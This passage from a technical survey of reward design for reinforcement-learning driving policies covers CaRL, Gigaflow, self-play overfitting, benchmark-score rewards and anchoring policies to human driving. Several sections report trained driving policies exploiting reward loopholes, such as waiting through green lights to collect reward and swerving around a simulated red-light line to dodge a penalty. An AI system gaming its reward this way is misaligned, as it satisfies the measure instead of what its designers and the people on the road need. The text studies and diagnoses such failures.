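Some rewards that produced good agents with one setting produced bad ones with another. When Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards by the agents' success, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. Being among the best rewards at γ = 0.99 was therefore a poor predictor of how a reward would do at γ = 0.8.

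In a second study, 30 experts each chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and tried to train the best agent they could. Sixty-eight percent overfitted their reward to their algorithm and settings, meaning that another reward would have done worse with those settings but better across a wider range. Fifty-three percent wrote a reward for which the highest-scoring policy did not solve the task.

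The second result is more worrying, because longer training makes it worse. Booth and colleagues trace some of these errors to how the experts thought about reward. The experts rated how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds those ratings up over the steps. For example, not being thirsty is moderately good, so it seems to deserve a moderate reward. But if that reward is large enough, the agent can stand at the water and drink for all 200 steps.

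These experiments involved no driving, and a grid world this small may exaggerate some effects and hide others. A driving reward has more terms, which leaves more room for overfitting. Something similar has happened in driving at least once. Jaeger and colleagues found that the reward used for Roach stopped producing usable policies when they computed each update from four times as much experience.

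Knox and colleagues let engineers tune hints freely if they keep them separate from the outcome reward, because hints are part of the training method. Engineers may also change the outcome reward if watching the policy has taught them something about what they want. For example, an engineer who sees the car pass the truck with centimetres to spare may realise that clearance matters to passengers even without a collision. Stuck training doesn't justify raising the outcome reward's weight on progress, because people don't value progress any more than they did before, but it would justify making that change to a hint.

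### Testing a trained policy for loopholes

When a trained policy does something undesirable, the reward may be at fault, or the policy may simply not have learned enough. Knox and colleagues suggest a way to find out:

1. Record a drive that contains the bad behaviour.
2. Make a second version of the drive with as few changes as possible, but without that behaviour.
3. Calculate the return of both.

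If the original drive earns more than the edited one, the reward probably has a loophole, and more training will make the behaviour more common. If the edited drive earns more, the reward already favours the better behaviour and the learner hasn't found it.

Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the rewards they surveyed, perhaps because the rewards' designers had already removed them through tuning, but subtler loopholes can remain after tuning.

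Jaeger and colleagues found that some policies trained with the reward from Roach learned to wait at green lights. This reward encourages the car to match a computed speed, even when that speed is 0 at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so a car that waits through the green is soon rewarded for standing still again.

Suppose the light is green for 10 seconds and then red for 30. Under the similar formula of Toromanoff and colleagues, with a desired speed of 36 km/h on green, a stationary car gets 0.1 per decision while the light is green and 1 while it is red. Over the 400 decisions, it gets 10 + 300 = 310 points. (This leaves out their rule that ends a drive if the car stands still for no reason.)

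In the edited drive, the car sets off on green. If it then drives perfectly for the same 40 seconds, it gets 400 points, so the test reveals no loophole. But a beginner that is 4 km/h off the desired speed, half a metre off the path and 2° off the right heading gets only 0.675 points per decision, or 270 in total, which is less than it would get by waiting.

So the edited drive should contain only driving that the policy is capable of, or the test can miss a trap that catches beginners. (These totals are undiscounted. Discounting makes waiting less attractive, because the badly paid green phase comes first. The risk of crashing makes it more attractive, because a crash ends the drive and all later reward.)

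The calculation also fits what happened later in training. Many of the policies eventually no longer waited at green lights, as expected once they drove well enough. But the final policy still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably because this made it more likely to catch the next red. An engineer who counted only collisions and completed routes could easily miss this. Jaeger and colleagues' own reward removes the incentive to wait because it is based on progress along the route, which the car can't make while waiting.

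### A failure analysis from 2026

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* shows how much an engineer can learn by watching individual failures. The researchers trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes, then tested them in CARLA. Their reward included penalties for collisions, hitting the edge of the road, hard acceleration and crossing a stop line at a red light. The policy they examined most closely had trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving.

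In an initial review of 110 red-light violations, about 84 percent happened when the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the intersection, but the training reward penalized only a car that touched the line while the light was red. In these cases, the policy was driving as it had been trained to, but the reward didn't match the metric.

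The other 16 percent, or about 18 violations, exploited a real loophole. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the intersection. The policy swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and avoided the penalty. If the drive were edited so that the car waited for green, the car would reach the same waypoints later, when discounting makes them worth less.

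The researchers propose adding a penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red. They are puzzled that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system on which they based their reward, ran very few red lights in CARLA even though, as far as they know, it modelled red lights in much the same way. Evidently, not every policy trained on a reward with a loophole learns to exploit it.

**Stop signs** were a case of a missing outcome. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers left out any penalty for failing to stop. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA:

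- In 62 percent, there was no other vehicle that the car had to give way to.
- In 24 percent, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign.
- In 14 percent, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

The reward covered collisions, and the policy had learned to avoid them at intersections, but it had not learned which car should go first. The researchers staged 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but in 59 percent of them the car on the main road gave way to the other. The researchers then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test. Its behaviour changed in only one encounter, so they had no evidence that it used the lines.

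Pedestrians fared somewhat better. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was crossing, the car stopped in 14 percent, passed behind them in 71 percent and cut in front of them in 15 percent. Passing close behind someone on a crosswalk avoids a collision, but many pedestrians would find it alarming.

The car learned some driving conventions that had no reward term of their own. In 128 scenarios where it started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes in time in all but one. An outcome missing from the reward is therefore only a warning, because the other terms are sometimes enough to produce it. But the resulting behaviour may not be human-like. For left turns, the car changed lanes only one to three seconds beforehand.

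Situations like the one at the parked truck also came up in the CARLA tests, where the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, and then neither moved again. In self-play, the oncoming driver is a copy of the same policy and may cooperate, but CARLA's cars didn't. Three of the policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened while it was passing in the oncoming lane.

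An extra reward term, such as a penalty for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, could fix some of these failures. Others are harder to express as a reward term. The researchers haven't found a general way to compute whether a car gave way correctly at a stop line, and suggest learning this from human driving instead.

### Looking inside the network

Watching a policy shows what it does in the situations that come up. With some networks, the engineer can also see which parts of the scene the network draws on. A network with *attention* gives each input a weight at every step, and the weights add up to 100 percent. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026) examined whether the reward changes these weights in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*.

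One experiment compared three policies that had the same architecture and were trained on the same recorded traffic data, but with different rewards. The basic reward penalized only collisions, driving off the road and running red lights. The minimal reward added a bonus for progress and a penalty for leaving the route. The complete reward added terms for comfort and speeding, and a penalty that grew as the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

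| Reward | Benchmark accuracy | Attention to the route | Attention to other road users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | not given |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 33.5% | 4.2% |
| Complete | 97.4% | 16.4% | 5.6% |

The policies performed almost identically on the benchmark but used different information. The policy that received no reward for following a route made little use of it. With the complete reward, attention shifted from the route towards other road users and the shape of the road.

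Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest using a policy's attention as a diagnostic for its reward. If an engineer adds a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles, attention to those vehicles should rise. They report this effect even in calm moments. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, the policy with the complete reward paid more attention to other road users than the one with the minimal reward, by an average of 151 percent. In the other 10, it paid the same amount of attention or less.

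Within individual drives, the complete-reward policy's attention to other road users rose with the risk of a collision, with an average correlation of 0.29. The correlation was only 0.09 when all the drives were pooled, because scenes differ in their risk and in the policy's baseline attention to other road users.

The evidence is still limited. The basic policy's attention figures come from only three scenarios, two of which ended early in a crash, while the other two policies drove 50. The policies also took different paths through the same scenes, so they didn't face identical risks. More attention to other road users didn't mean safer driving in this sample. The complete-reward policy ended 8 of its 50 drives early by colliding or leaving the road, while the minimal-reward policy ended none that way.

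Attention weights also don't prove that an input affects the car's decisions. Hiding the input, as the Tartu researchers did with the stop lines, tests this more directly and works with any network. Attention can help the engineer choose which input to hide first.

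## Few terms or many in large-scale training

In 2025, two research groups tried to eliminate the repeated rebalancing of a weighted sum, in opposite ways. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy called CaRL with a reward that gives points only for progress along the route. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, kept many terms in their system, Gigaflow, but trained a single policy on random weightings of them so that they could choose the weights after training.

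### One source of reward

CaRL's reward for each decision is

reward = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car has covered since its last decision. Each p is a penalty factor that is 1 while the car obeys a particular rule and falls towards 0 when the car breaks it. T is a terminal penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light, and 0 otherwise.

Six events end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route, and standing still for 90 seconds. Five milder faults only reduce the reward for progress:

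- Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane sets the factor to 0.
- Outside intersections, the factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking.
- Speeding lowers the factor to 0 at 8 km/h over the limit.
- Being within one second of a collision, if nobody changes course, halves the reward.
- Breaking all six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning also halves it, and breaking fewer costs proportionally less.

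The last two penalties stay in force for 50 seconds. On the 1 km drive, each metre is worth 0.1 points:

| What the car does | Progress | Factor | Reward for the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drives at 36 km/h in the lane centre | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Drives at 40 km/h where the limit is 36 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Waits at the red light | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brakes hard, breaks two comfort limits, then drives on | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
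| Passes the truck in the oncoming lane | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hits something | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9, and the drive ends |

This works better at the parked truck than the additive lane penalty discussed earlier. The car earns nothing for the 40 m it drives in the oncoming lane, so it loses 4 of the 100 points by passing, but it can still earn 16 for the other 160 m. If it waits, it earns nothing more. The penalty factors can reduce the reward for a metre of driving to zero but not below it. The loss also depends on distance instead of time, so a car that passes at half speed still loses 4 points, whereas under the additive penalty its loss would double.

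The 50-second penalties are an exception because they depend on time. After a near miss, a car could in principle stop for 50 seconds and then collect the full reward for the rest of the route, but discounting makes this unattractive. With γ = 0.99, which Jaeger and colleagues used, a delay of 500 decisions reduces the value of later rewards by more than 99 percent.

The reward is dense, since a moving car gets feedback at almost every decision, but it mostly specifies the outcome, not how fast to approach the truck or which gap to take. The clearest exception is the lane-centre factor, which Jaeger and colleagues included because, without it, the policy learned to drive but used the whole road surface regardless of lane markings.

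The reward has eleven conditions, more than the number of terms in many weighted sums. It is simple because the car earns points only for progress, so it can't make up for a lack of progress by doing well on something else.

### What happened with larger batches

PPO computes each update to the network from a sample of recent decisions, called a mini-batch. Larger mini-batches make it easier to spread training over many simulators, so a reward that works only with small mini-batches is hard to scale.

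Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with Roach's, which adds up scores for matching a speed, position and heading computed by rules. They tested the policies on 36 CARLA routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards and traffic moving at up to 80 km/h. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the Driving Score over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
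| --- | --- | --- |
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The more detailed guidance in Roach's reward helped with small mini-batches, but with larger ones the policy trained on it didn't drive at all on many routes. A stationary car can keep a perfect position and heading and lose only the speed part of the reward. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

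The researchers hypothesize that standing still is a local optimum, a behavior that any small change makes worse even though a large change would improve it. Small mini-batches give noisy updates that may knock the policy out of such an optimum by chance, while larger ones average out the noise. CaRL gives a stationary car no reward, so there is less incentive to stand still.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The researchers enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much experience for each round of updates. If the total stayed at 10 million decisions, as it appears to have, the policies were updated a quarter as many times. A policy that had only just learned to accelerate by the end of training might need more time. But CaRL's reward did better with the same number of updates, so a shortage of updates can't be the whole explanation unless Roach's reward needs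 more of them.

The best results with the two rewards are also fairly close, at 34 and 38. The case for CaRL's reward therefore depends mostly on how the two perform with more training experience.

### From 10 million to 300 million decisions

Jaeger and colleagues then changed what the policy sees. Earlier versions received a lane-level map of the planned route and followed it almost exactly, even where the reward let them choose another lane. They changed lanes at fixed points and collided with other cars. The researchers therefore showed the route only inside intersections and widened the policy's view. This reduced collisions, but the car took more wrong turns. Average route completion fell from 94 to 63 percent, and the Driving Score fell from 38 to 31. The researchers then trained for 300 million decisions with mini-batches of 16,384, which took a week on eight GPUs. This raised route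 completion to 82 percent and the Driving Score to 64.

CaRL scored 64, while Roach scored 22 with its original training settings. Better settings alone raised Roach's score to 34. Nobody in this comparison trained Roach's reward for 300 million decisions, so the extra experience accounts for an unknown part of CaRL's lead.

The rule-based planner PDM-Lite still scored higher, at 73. It had an unfair advantage, because it had advance information about which kind of hazard was coming and special rules for some kinds. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

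These scores don't measure comfort, and CaRL's comfort limits in CARLA are very loose. They allow braking at up to 20 m/s², enough to stop a car travelling at 10 m/s in 2.5 m, compared with about 12 m under the Autoware limit given earlier. Jaeger and colleagues explain that CARLA has no human reference values for comfortable driving, so they set limits the policy could easily meet. They acknowledge that the driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

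In nuPlan, they used limits taken from human driving, but another part of the reward needed changing. A nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing, the car has no more progress to make and nothing to lose by crashing. The policies rushed to complete the route and paid less attention to collisions. The researchers added a survival bonus, which gives the car points simply for every step it lasts, and reduced the weight of the original reward:

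new reward = 0.4 × original reward + 60 / 150

A scene has 150 steps, so the bonus adds up to 60 points and a perfect drive still earns 100. After training on 500 million decisions with this change, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). These were the highest scores among the purely learned planners in the comparison.

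### Does a crash still beat parking?

Under CaRL's reward in CARLA, a car that drives perfectly to the halfway point and then crashes gets 50 − 1 = 49 points. A parked car gets 0, so the reward fails the check by a wide margin.

In nuPlan, the survival bonus reverses the order, so a parked car scores 60 points and one that crashes halfway scores 0.4 × 49 + 30 = 49.6. The reward therefore passes the check, although the researchers added the bonus for a different reason. It does less well on risk tolerance, because driving and parking earn the same reward when the car completes about 21 percent of its scenes. A policy could crash in nearly four scenes out of five and still match a parked car.

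Once a policy can drive, the main deterrent to crashing is the progress it would lose. With γ = 0.99, that progress is worth about 10 points at any moment on a long open road, ten times the terminal penalty.

That deterrent is weak when the car can avoid a risk by waiting briefly. Suppose the car is waiting at the truck, 200 m from its destination, and a safe gap will open in three seconds. With discounting, pulling out safely now is worth 5.35 points, and doing so three seconds later is worth 3.96. Going now therefore earns more on average if the risk of a crash is below 22 percent. With a terminal penalty of 60 instead of 1, the limit would be about 2 percent.

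Few human drivers would accept a 22 percent chance of a crash to save three seconds. The calculation doesn't show how often CaRL takes such risks, since the right moment to pull out is rarely so clear, and its collision rate with other vehicles was about a seventh of Roach's. But more training won't remove the preference for these risks, because the policy is maximising the reward correctly. Knox and colleagues' proposal to raise the penalty as the policy improves could be combined with CaRL's formula, since the small penalty was meant to help a policy early in training, and after 300 million decisions the policy is past that stage.

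### Many terms with random weights

Gigaflow's reward has terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying centred in the lane and aligned with it, obeying red lights and stop signs, and keeping acceleration and jerk within limits. In a method called *reward conditioning*, every vehicle draws its own weights for these terms at random before each simulated drive and receives them as an extra input. The same network controls every vehicle and learns to drive under any weighting in the range. For example, it learns that it can run red lights when their weight is low but must stop when the weight is high.

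The vehicles can't see each other's weights or goals, so a car in a training scene has to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic, without knowing in advance which is which. Random weights give self-play this wider variety of opponents, and they also let the engineer choose a driving style later.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a reward closely based on Gigaflow's and gives the weights for three styles. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. The table shows the penalties for two events under each style. The penalty for the second event is calculated assuming that the car passes at 10 m/s and counts as being in the oncoming lane for 40 decisions.

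| Event | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash at 10 m/s | −1.2 | −4 | −4 |
| Passing the truck | −0.01 | −0.36 | −1.1 |

The aggressive car loses almost nothing by passing. The normal car loses about a third of what it earns at the goal, so it should pass if the risk is low. The cautious car loses more than the goal is worth, so it should stay behind the truck. An engineer who had trained only the cautious version would have to change the reward weights and retrain. With reward conditioning, they can change the input and test the same network.

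Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained at a far larger scale than any earlier driving study. Their simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. In under ten days on one eight-GPU machine, the policy made more than a trillion decisions and covered 1.6 billion km, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. The run cost less than $8,000, based on their estimate of under $5 per million km.

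The policy learned difficult skills late in training. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway and the vehicles had to merge. After 100 million decisions, they left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they could drive forward without hitting anything, but only those nearest the open lane got through. After 100 billion, all of them merged reliably. Where road closures forced three streams of traffic into one, the policy needed a trillion decisions to learn to make left turns and U-turns reliably. It also learned to overtake a vehicle that had stopped in the road ahead.

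Gigaflow's results suggest that a large number of terms doesn't by itself prevent training with large mini-batches. Gigaflow used mini-batches of 256,000 decisions, 250 times the size at which Roach's reward failed. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the terms. Under any of the three weightings above, a car parked in the middle of its lane for 100 seconds would earn less than 0.1 points, while reaching the goal earns 1. Roach's reward gives a parked car a large share of the maximum at every step. But the two systems differ in many other ways, including the simulator and the amount of training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

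### How well Gigaflow drives

The same Gigaflow policy beat the best specialised planners on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training on any of the three benchmarks. On nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers reviewed each one and judged 9 unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise. In 4, a simulated pedestrian walked into the car while it was stationary or swerving away, and in 2, another vehicle ran a red light.

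The claim "without training on any of them" needs some qualification. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so the CARLA test involved familiar kinds of road. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that the Waymax test took its route from the recorded human drive, which can reveal the lane the human chose.

For a longer test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set every vehicle's weights to prioritise safety. The vehicles averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. The comparison favours the simulation, because every other driver was a copy of the same cautious policy, perception was mostly reliable, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training.

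Jaeger and colleagues raise two objections to the method. The network has to learn many policies when the engineer needs only one, which may require more experience, and someone still has to choose the weights at the end. A version of CaRL tuned for nuPlan scored 93.1 in IDM traffic after a billion decisions, while Gigaflow scored 93.8 after a thousand times as many. These counts exaggerate the gap in efficiency, because Gigaflow's total includes the decisions of every vehicle in a scene, and its simulator is so fast that the two systems needed similar amounts of computing.

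Choosing the weights is easier than with a fixed sum, because the engineer can try new ones by testing the policy again instead of retraining it. But the engineer also has to choose the range of weights to sample during training. A range that is too narrow may leave out the style they want, while with one that is too wide, the policy trains largely on styles nobody needs, among other drivers who behave unrealistically.

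*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a later attempt to build on Gigaflow, had mixed results. Changing the weights produced the intended variety of driving styles, but the policies fell short of Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax. The policy examined most closely had less than 1 percent of Gigaflow's driving experience. The paper lists scale and reward design among the main remaining problems, but its results can't show which matters more.

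### Overfitting to copies of itself

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced BehaviorBench, a set of tests for policies trained in PufferDrive. The paper used self-play to train one policy on a simple reward and another on a complex one, keeping the reward weights fixed. The simple reward covered only goals, collisions and leaving the road, and the complex one added comfort, lane position and several smaller terms. Each policy trained for 100 billion decisions, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs.

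The researchers then tested both policies in 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions. When copies of the policy drove the other cars, the simple-reward policy had almost no at-fault collisions. In IDM traffic, its collision rate was about ten times as high and didn't fall steadily with more training. The complex-reward policy showed the same pattern with a larger gap.

These policies had probably come to rely on cooperation from copies of themselves, as the Tartu policy did when it overtook. An IDM car, which mainly responds to the vehicle ahead in its own lane, may not cooperate. Additional terms for comfort or lane position don't address this. A higher collision penalty didn't either, since the complex reward's penalty was six times the simple reward's even before adding the part that depends on speed.

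The reason the complex reward did worse is less clear. Perhaps the extra terms made the policy's driving more regular, so it relied more on other cars behaving the same way. Each reward also had only one set of weights, and another set might have given a different result. The evidence that both rewards overfit is stronger than the evidence that the complex one overfits more.

Varied opponents are a more direct remedy. The researchers credit Gigaflow's random weights with reducing the problem, but Gigaflow required an enormous training run. Their alternative combines a policy trained on the simple reward with PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. PDM-Closed simulates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds and offsets and picks the one that scores best. If all 15 fail, the policy takes over. On the difficult scenes in IDM traffic, the combination scored 48.5 out of 100, compared with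 46.7 for the policy alone and 24.0 for PDM-Closed alone.

On nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 scenes, known as Val14, the rules are nearly sufficient on their own. The following table gives results in IDM traffic, where higher is better in every column. The first policy learned by self-play on nuPlan's maps, using BehaviorBench's simple reward.

| Planner | Overall | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort |
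| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reward, self-play | 67.2 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 92.3 | 39.2 |
| CaRL | 90.6 | 97.1 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 88.6 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | 93.1 | 97.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 90.3 | 94.7 |

A planner that follows its lane and checks 15 options for collisions therefore beats the standard version of CaRL. BehaviorBench concludes that Val14 barely tests whether a planner can negotiate with other drivers. A high score on Val14 is weak evidence that a reward would teach a car to get past the truck.

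The self-play policy's very simple reward leaves out comfort and near-collisions. In the table, that policy made as much progress as the others but drove uncomfortably and often came close to a collision. CaRL's reward has factors for both, and its policy did far better on each. However, the two policies trained in different simulators against different traffic, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

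Adding terms had a smaller effect on similarity to human driving. In the difficult scenes, policies with Gigaflow-style rewards scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on WOSAC's measure of realism, compared with 0.64 for the simple reward. SMART, which imitates human drivers, scored 0.74, and the recorded humans scored 0.80. However, the policy with the simple reward stayed closer to the human's recorded position, at an average distance of 6.5 m, compared with 7.3 to 9.8 m for the three styles in the table above. The cautious style was the furthest away, presumably because it fell behind.

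### Using a benchmark score as the reward

An engineer can copy the weights from the benchmark instead of choosing them. nuPlan's score takes a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, in the ratio 5:5:4:2. It then multiplies the average by penalties for failures such as at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and making too little progress.

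Jaeger and colleagues built the tuned version of CaRL this way. They replaced the factors for time to collision, speeding and comfort with terms added to progress in nuPlan's ratio, and doubled the training to a billion decisions. As the table shows, the score rose by 2.5 points, enough to overtake PDM-Closed. The tuned version also beat PDM-Closed in replayed traffic. Most of the improvement came from comfort and progress, while the collision result hardly changed. Since the researchers changed both the reward and the amount of training, the new reward may explain only part of the improvement.

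Adding the terms together brings back the problem with parking. A stationary car breaks no speed limit, feels no jerk and isn't approaching anything, so it can earn 11 of the 16 parts of the weighted average without moving. This is hard to see in nuPlan because the car starts at the recorded human's speed and has to drive from the first step, and replayed traffic may hit it if it stops. CARLA has neither protection, and preliminary experiments with this reward there gave worse driving. Jaeger and colleagues recommend it only to people who want a high nuPlan score.

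Fine-tuning on this reward could also make a policy pretrained by imitation drift towards stopping. Keeping nuPlan's progress multiplier in the training reward would fix this particular problem.

Training a policy on a benchmark's score also gives it no incentive for behaviour the score leaves out. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations, penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. Running a red light can therefore raise the score. BehaviorBench's score combines safety, reaching the goal, comfort and lane position, but its scenes have no traffic lights or stop signs. The hybrid planner uses this score to choose among the learned policy's suggested actions, which gives it some advantage over planners that don't.

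Benchmarks can also reward driving that differs from a human's. The human drivers recorded in nuPlan do worse on the speed-limit measure than almost every planner in Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, because people often drive slightly over the limit to maintain their progress. A policy trained on the score learns to stay within the limit, whatever the surrounding traffic is doing. Exact replays of the human drives scored 96.4 among the original traffic but only 82.0 among IDM cars, well below tuned CaRL's 93.1. The score drops because the replayed car can't respond to the IDM cars.

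## Using human driving data to supply missing preferences

Benchmark scores and all the rewards described so far leave out some of what people expect of a driver. Even a correct outcome reward, such as +1 for arriving safely and −1 for crashing or leaving the road, leaves most of how the car drives unspecified. An engineer can add the missing preferences to the reward one term at a time, or use recordings of human drivers to supply them.

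### Many policies earn the same return

On the 1 km drive, a car that arrives without hitting anything gets an undiscounted return of 1, whether it keeps to its lane or drives the whole way in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Cornelisse and colleagues give the last two examples and also mention driving sideways. Their simulator limits sideways sliding, but it lets a car move backwards as fast as forwards, up to 3.5 m in a tenth of a second, or 126 km/h.

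Discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more than a later one that would otherwise earn the same reward. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 38 steps, the average for the policy trained without human data, is worth 0.68. Arriving after 64 steps, the average with human data, is worth 0.53, so driving at the more human pace earns 23 percent less. Longer training won't slow the car down, because the reward favours arriving sooner.

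The engineer can rule out some of this by hand. The reward in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* has a term for the angle between the car and its lane. At the term's highest weight, facing backwards for one second cancels the reward for reaching a waypoint.

It is harder to write a term for behaviour that depends on what other drivers expect. Suppose the car reaches the parked truck just as another car approaches in the opposite lane:

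| | Oncoming car keeps going | Oncoming car stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car behind the truck pulls out | They crash | Both arrive |
| Car behind the truck waits | Both arrive | Neither moves |

Human drivers normally expect the car whose lane is blocked to wait. In self-play, the opposite convention works just as well, because both cars run the same policy and so follow the same convention. A policy that learned this opposite convention will pull out in front of a human who keeps going.

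*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) makes the same argument about which side of the road to drive on. Copies of the same driver have no reason to prefer the left or the right. They may also drive much closer together than human reaction times allow, since each car is dealing with others that behave exactly as it does.

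Chess doesn't have this problem because it is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a perfect opponent can't beat a strategy, neither can one with odd habits, so a reward of +1 for winning is enough to train a strong player, however strange its style. In driving, both cars gain by agreeing on who goes first, so a policy that drives perfectly among copies of itself can still be dangerous among people.

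*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* measured how much worse such policies drive among cars that aren't copies of themselves. On its difficult scenes, the policy trained on the simple reward scored 59.5 out of 100 among its own copies, 48.5 among cars driven by the imitation model SMART, and 38.8 among replayed human drivers. Part of the drop from 48.5 to 38.8 occurs because replayed cars can't react, but that doesn't explain the drop from 59.5 to 48.5, since SMART's cars do react.

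The most extreme examples, such as driving in reverse, are still hypothetical. In videos of their policy trained without human data, Cornelisse and colleagues describe milder behavior: very fast driving and swerving around other cars. The recorded scenes probably helped keep it mild, since a car that starts in the right-hand lane with a destination a short way ahead in the same lane has little to gain by changing sides, and a 1 km drive leaves more room for odd habits.

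### Training towards an anchor

The remedy that Cornelisse and colleagues propose keeps the sparse reward and adds a pull towards human driving. They call it spiced self-play, and it has four steps:

1. **Recover the human's actions.** The researchers take nine-second recordings from Waymo's dataset and calculate how far the car moved and turned in each tenth of a second. They use only Waymo's own car, with a human driver at the wheel, because its recorded positions are the most accurate.
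2. **Fit an anchor policy.** A network learns to give a high probability to the action that the human took in each situation. This is ordinary imitation learning.
3. **Freeze the anchor**, so that it no longer changes.
4. **Train a new policy from scratch** by self-play with PPO. It receives the +1 and −1 as before, plus a penalty that grows as its action probabilities move away from the anchor's.

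Thirty minutes of human driving comes to 200 recordings, or about 18,000 decisions. Training then minimises

L = L_PPO + λ × average of D(τ ‖ π)

where L_PPO is PPO's usual loss, τ is the anchor, π is the policy and λ is the penalty weight, which the researchers set to 0.075. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(τ ‖ π) = sum over all actions a of τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

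It is zero when the policy and the anchor agree completely, and large when the policy gives a very low probability to something the anchor often does.

The average covers situations that the policy reaches during self-play, whereas the imitation term that Lu and colleagues added to their objective covered only recorded situations. Here the anchor provides feedback at every decision, although its predictions may be poor in situations unlike any in its data.

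**A two-action example.** Treat the choice at the truck as a single decision. In this situation, the anchor waits with probability 0.8 and pulls out with probability 0.2, while the policy pulls out with probability 0.9. The divergence is

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

With λ = 0.075, the penalty is 0.10. Whether this penalty is worth accepting depends on how much more reward the policy gets by pulling out. The table shows the probability of pulling out that best balances expected reward against the penalty.

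| Extra reward for pulling out instead of waiting | λ = 0.0075 | λ = 0.075 | λ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 53% | 22% |
| 1 | 99% | 94% | 53% |

When both actions earn the same reward, the policy copies the anchor whatever the weight, so the anchor supplies a preference that the reward lacks. When the difference in reward is large, the reward mostly determines which one the policy chooses.

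If the weight is too low, a gain of 0.1 is enough to override the human tendency to wait. If it is too high, the policy still pulls out 9 percent of the time when that loses a full point, because the anchor sometimes pulls out in situations that look the same.

(The numbers only illustrate the tradeoff. PPO implementations often rescale the estimated gains in each batch, so a given λ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points.)

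### What 30 minutes of driving changed

Cornelisse and colleagues trained each policy for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then tested each policy on 10,000 scenes not used in training, where it drove one car among replayed human drivers. A clean arrival means the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

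| Training | Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | none | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
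| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

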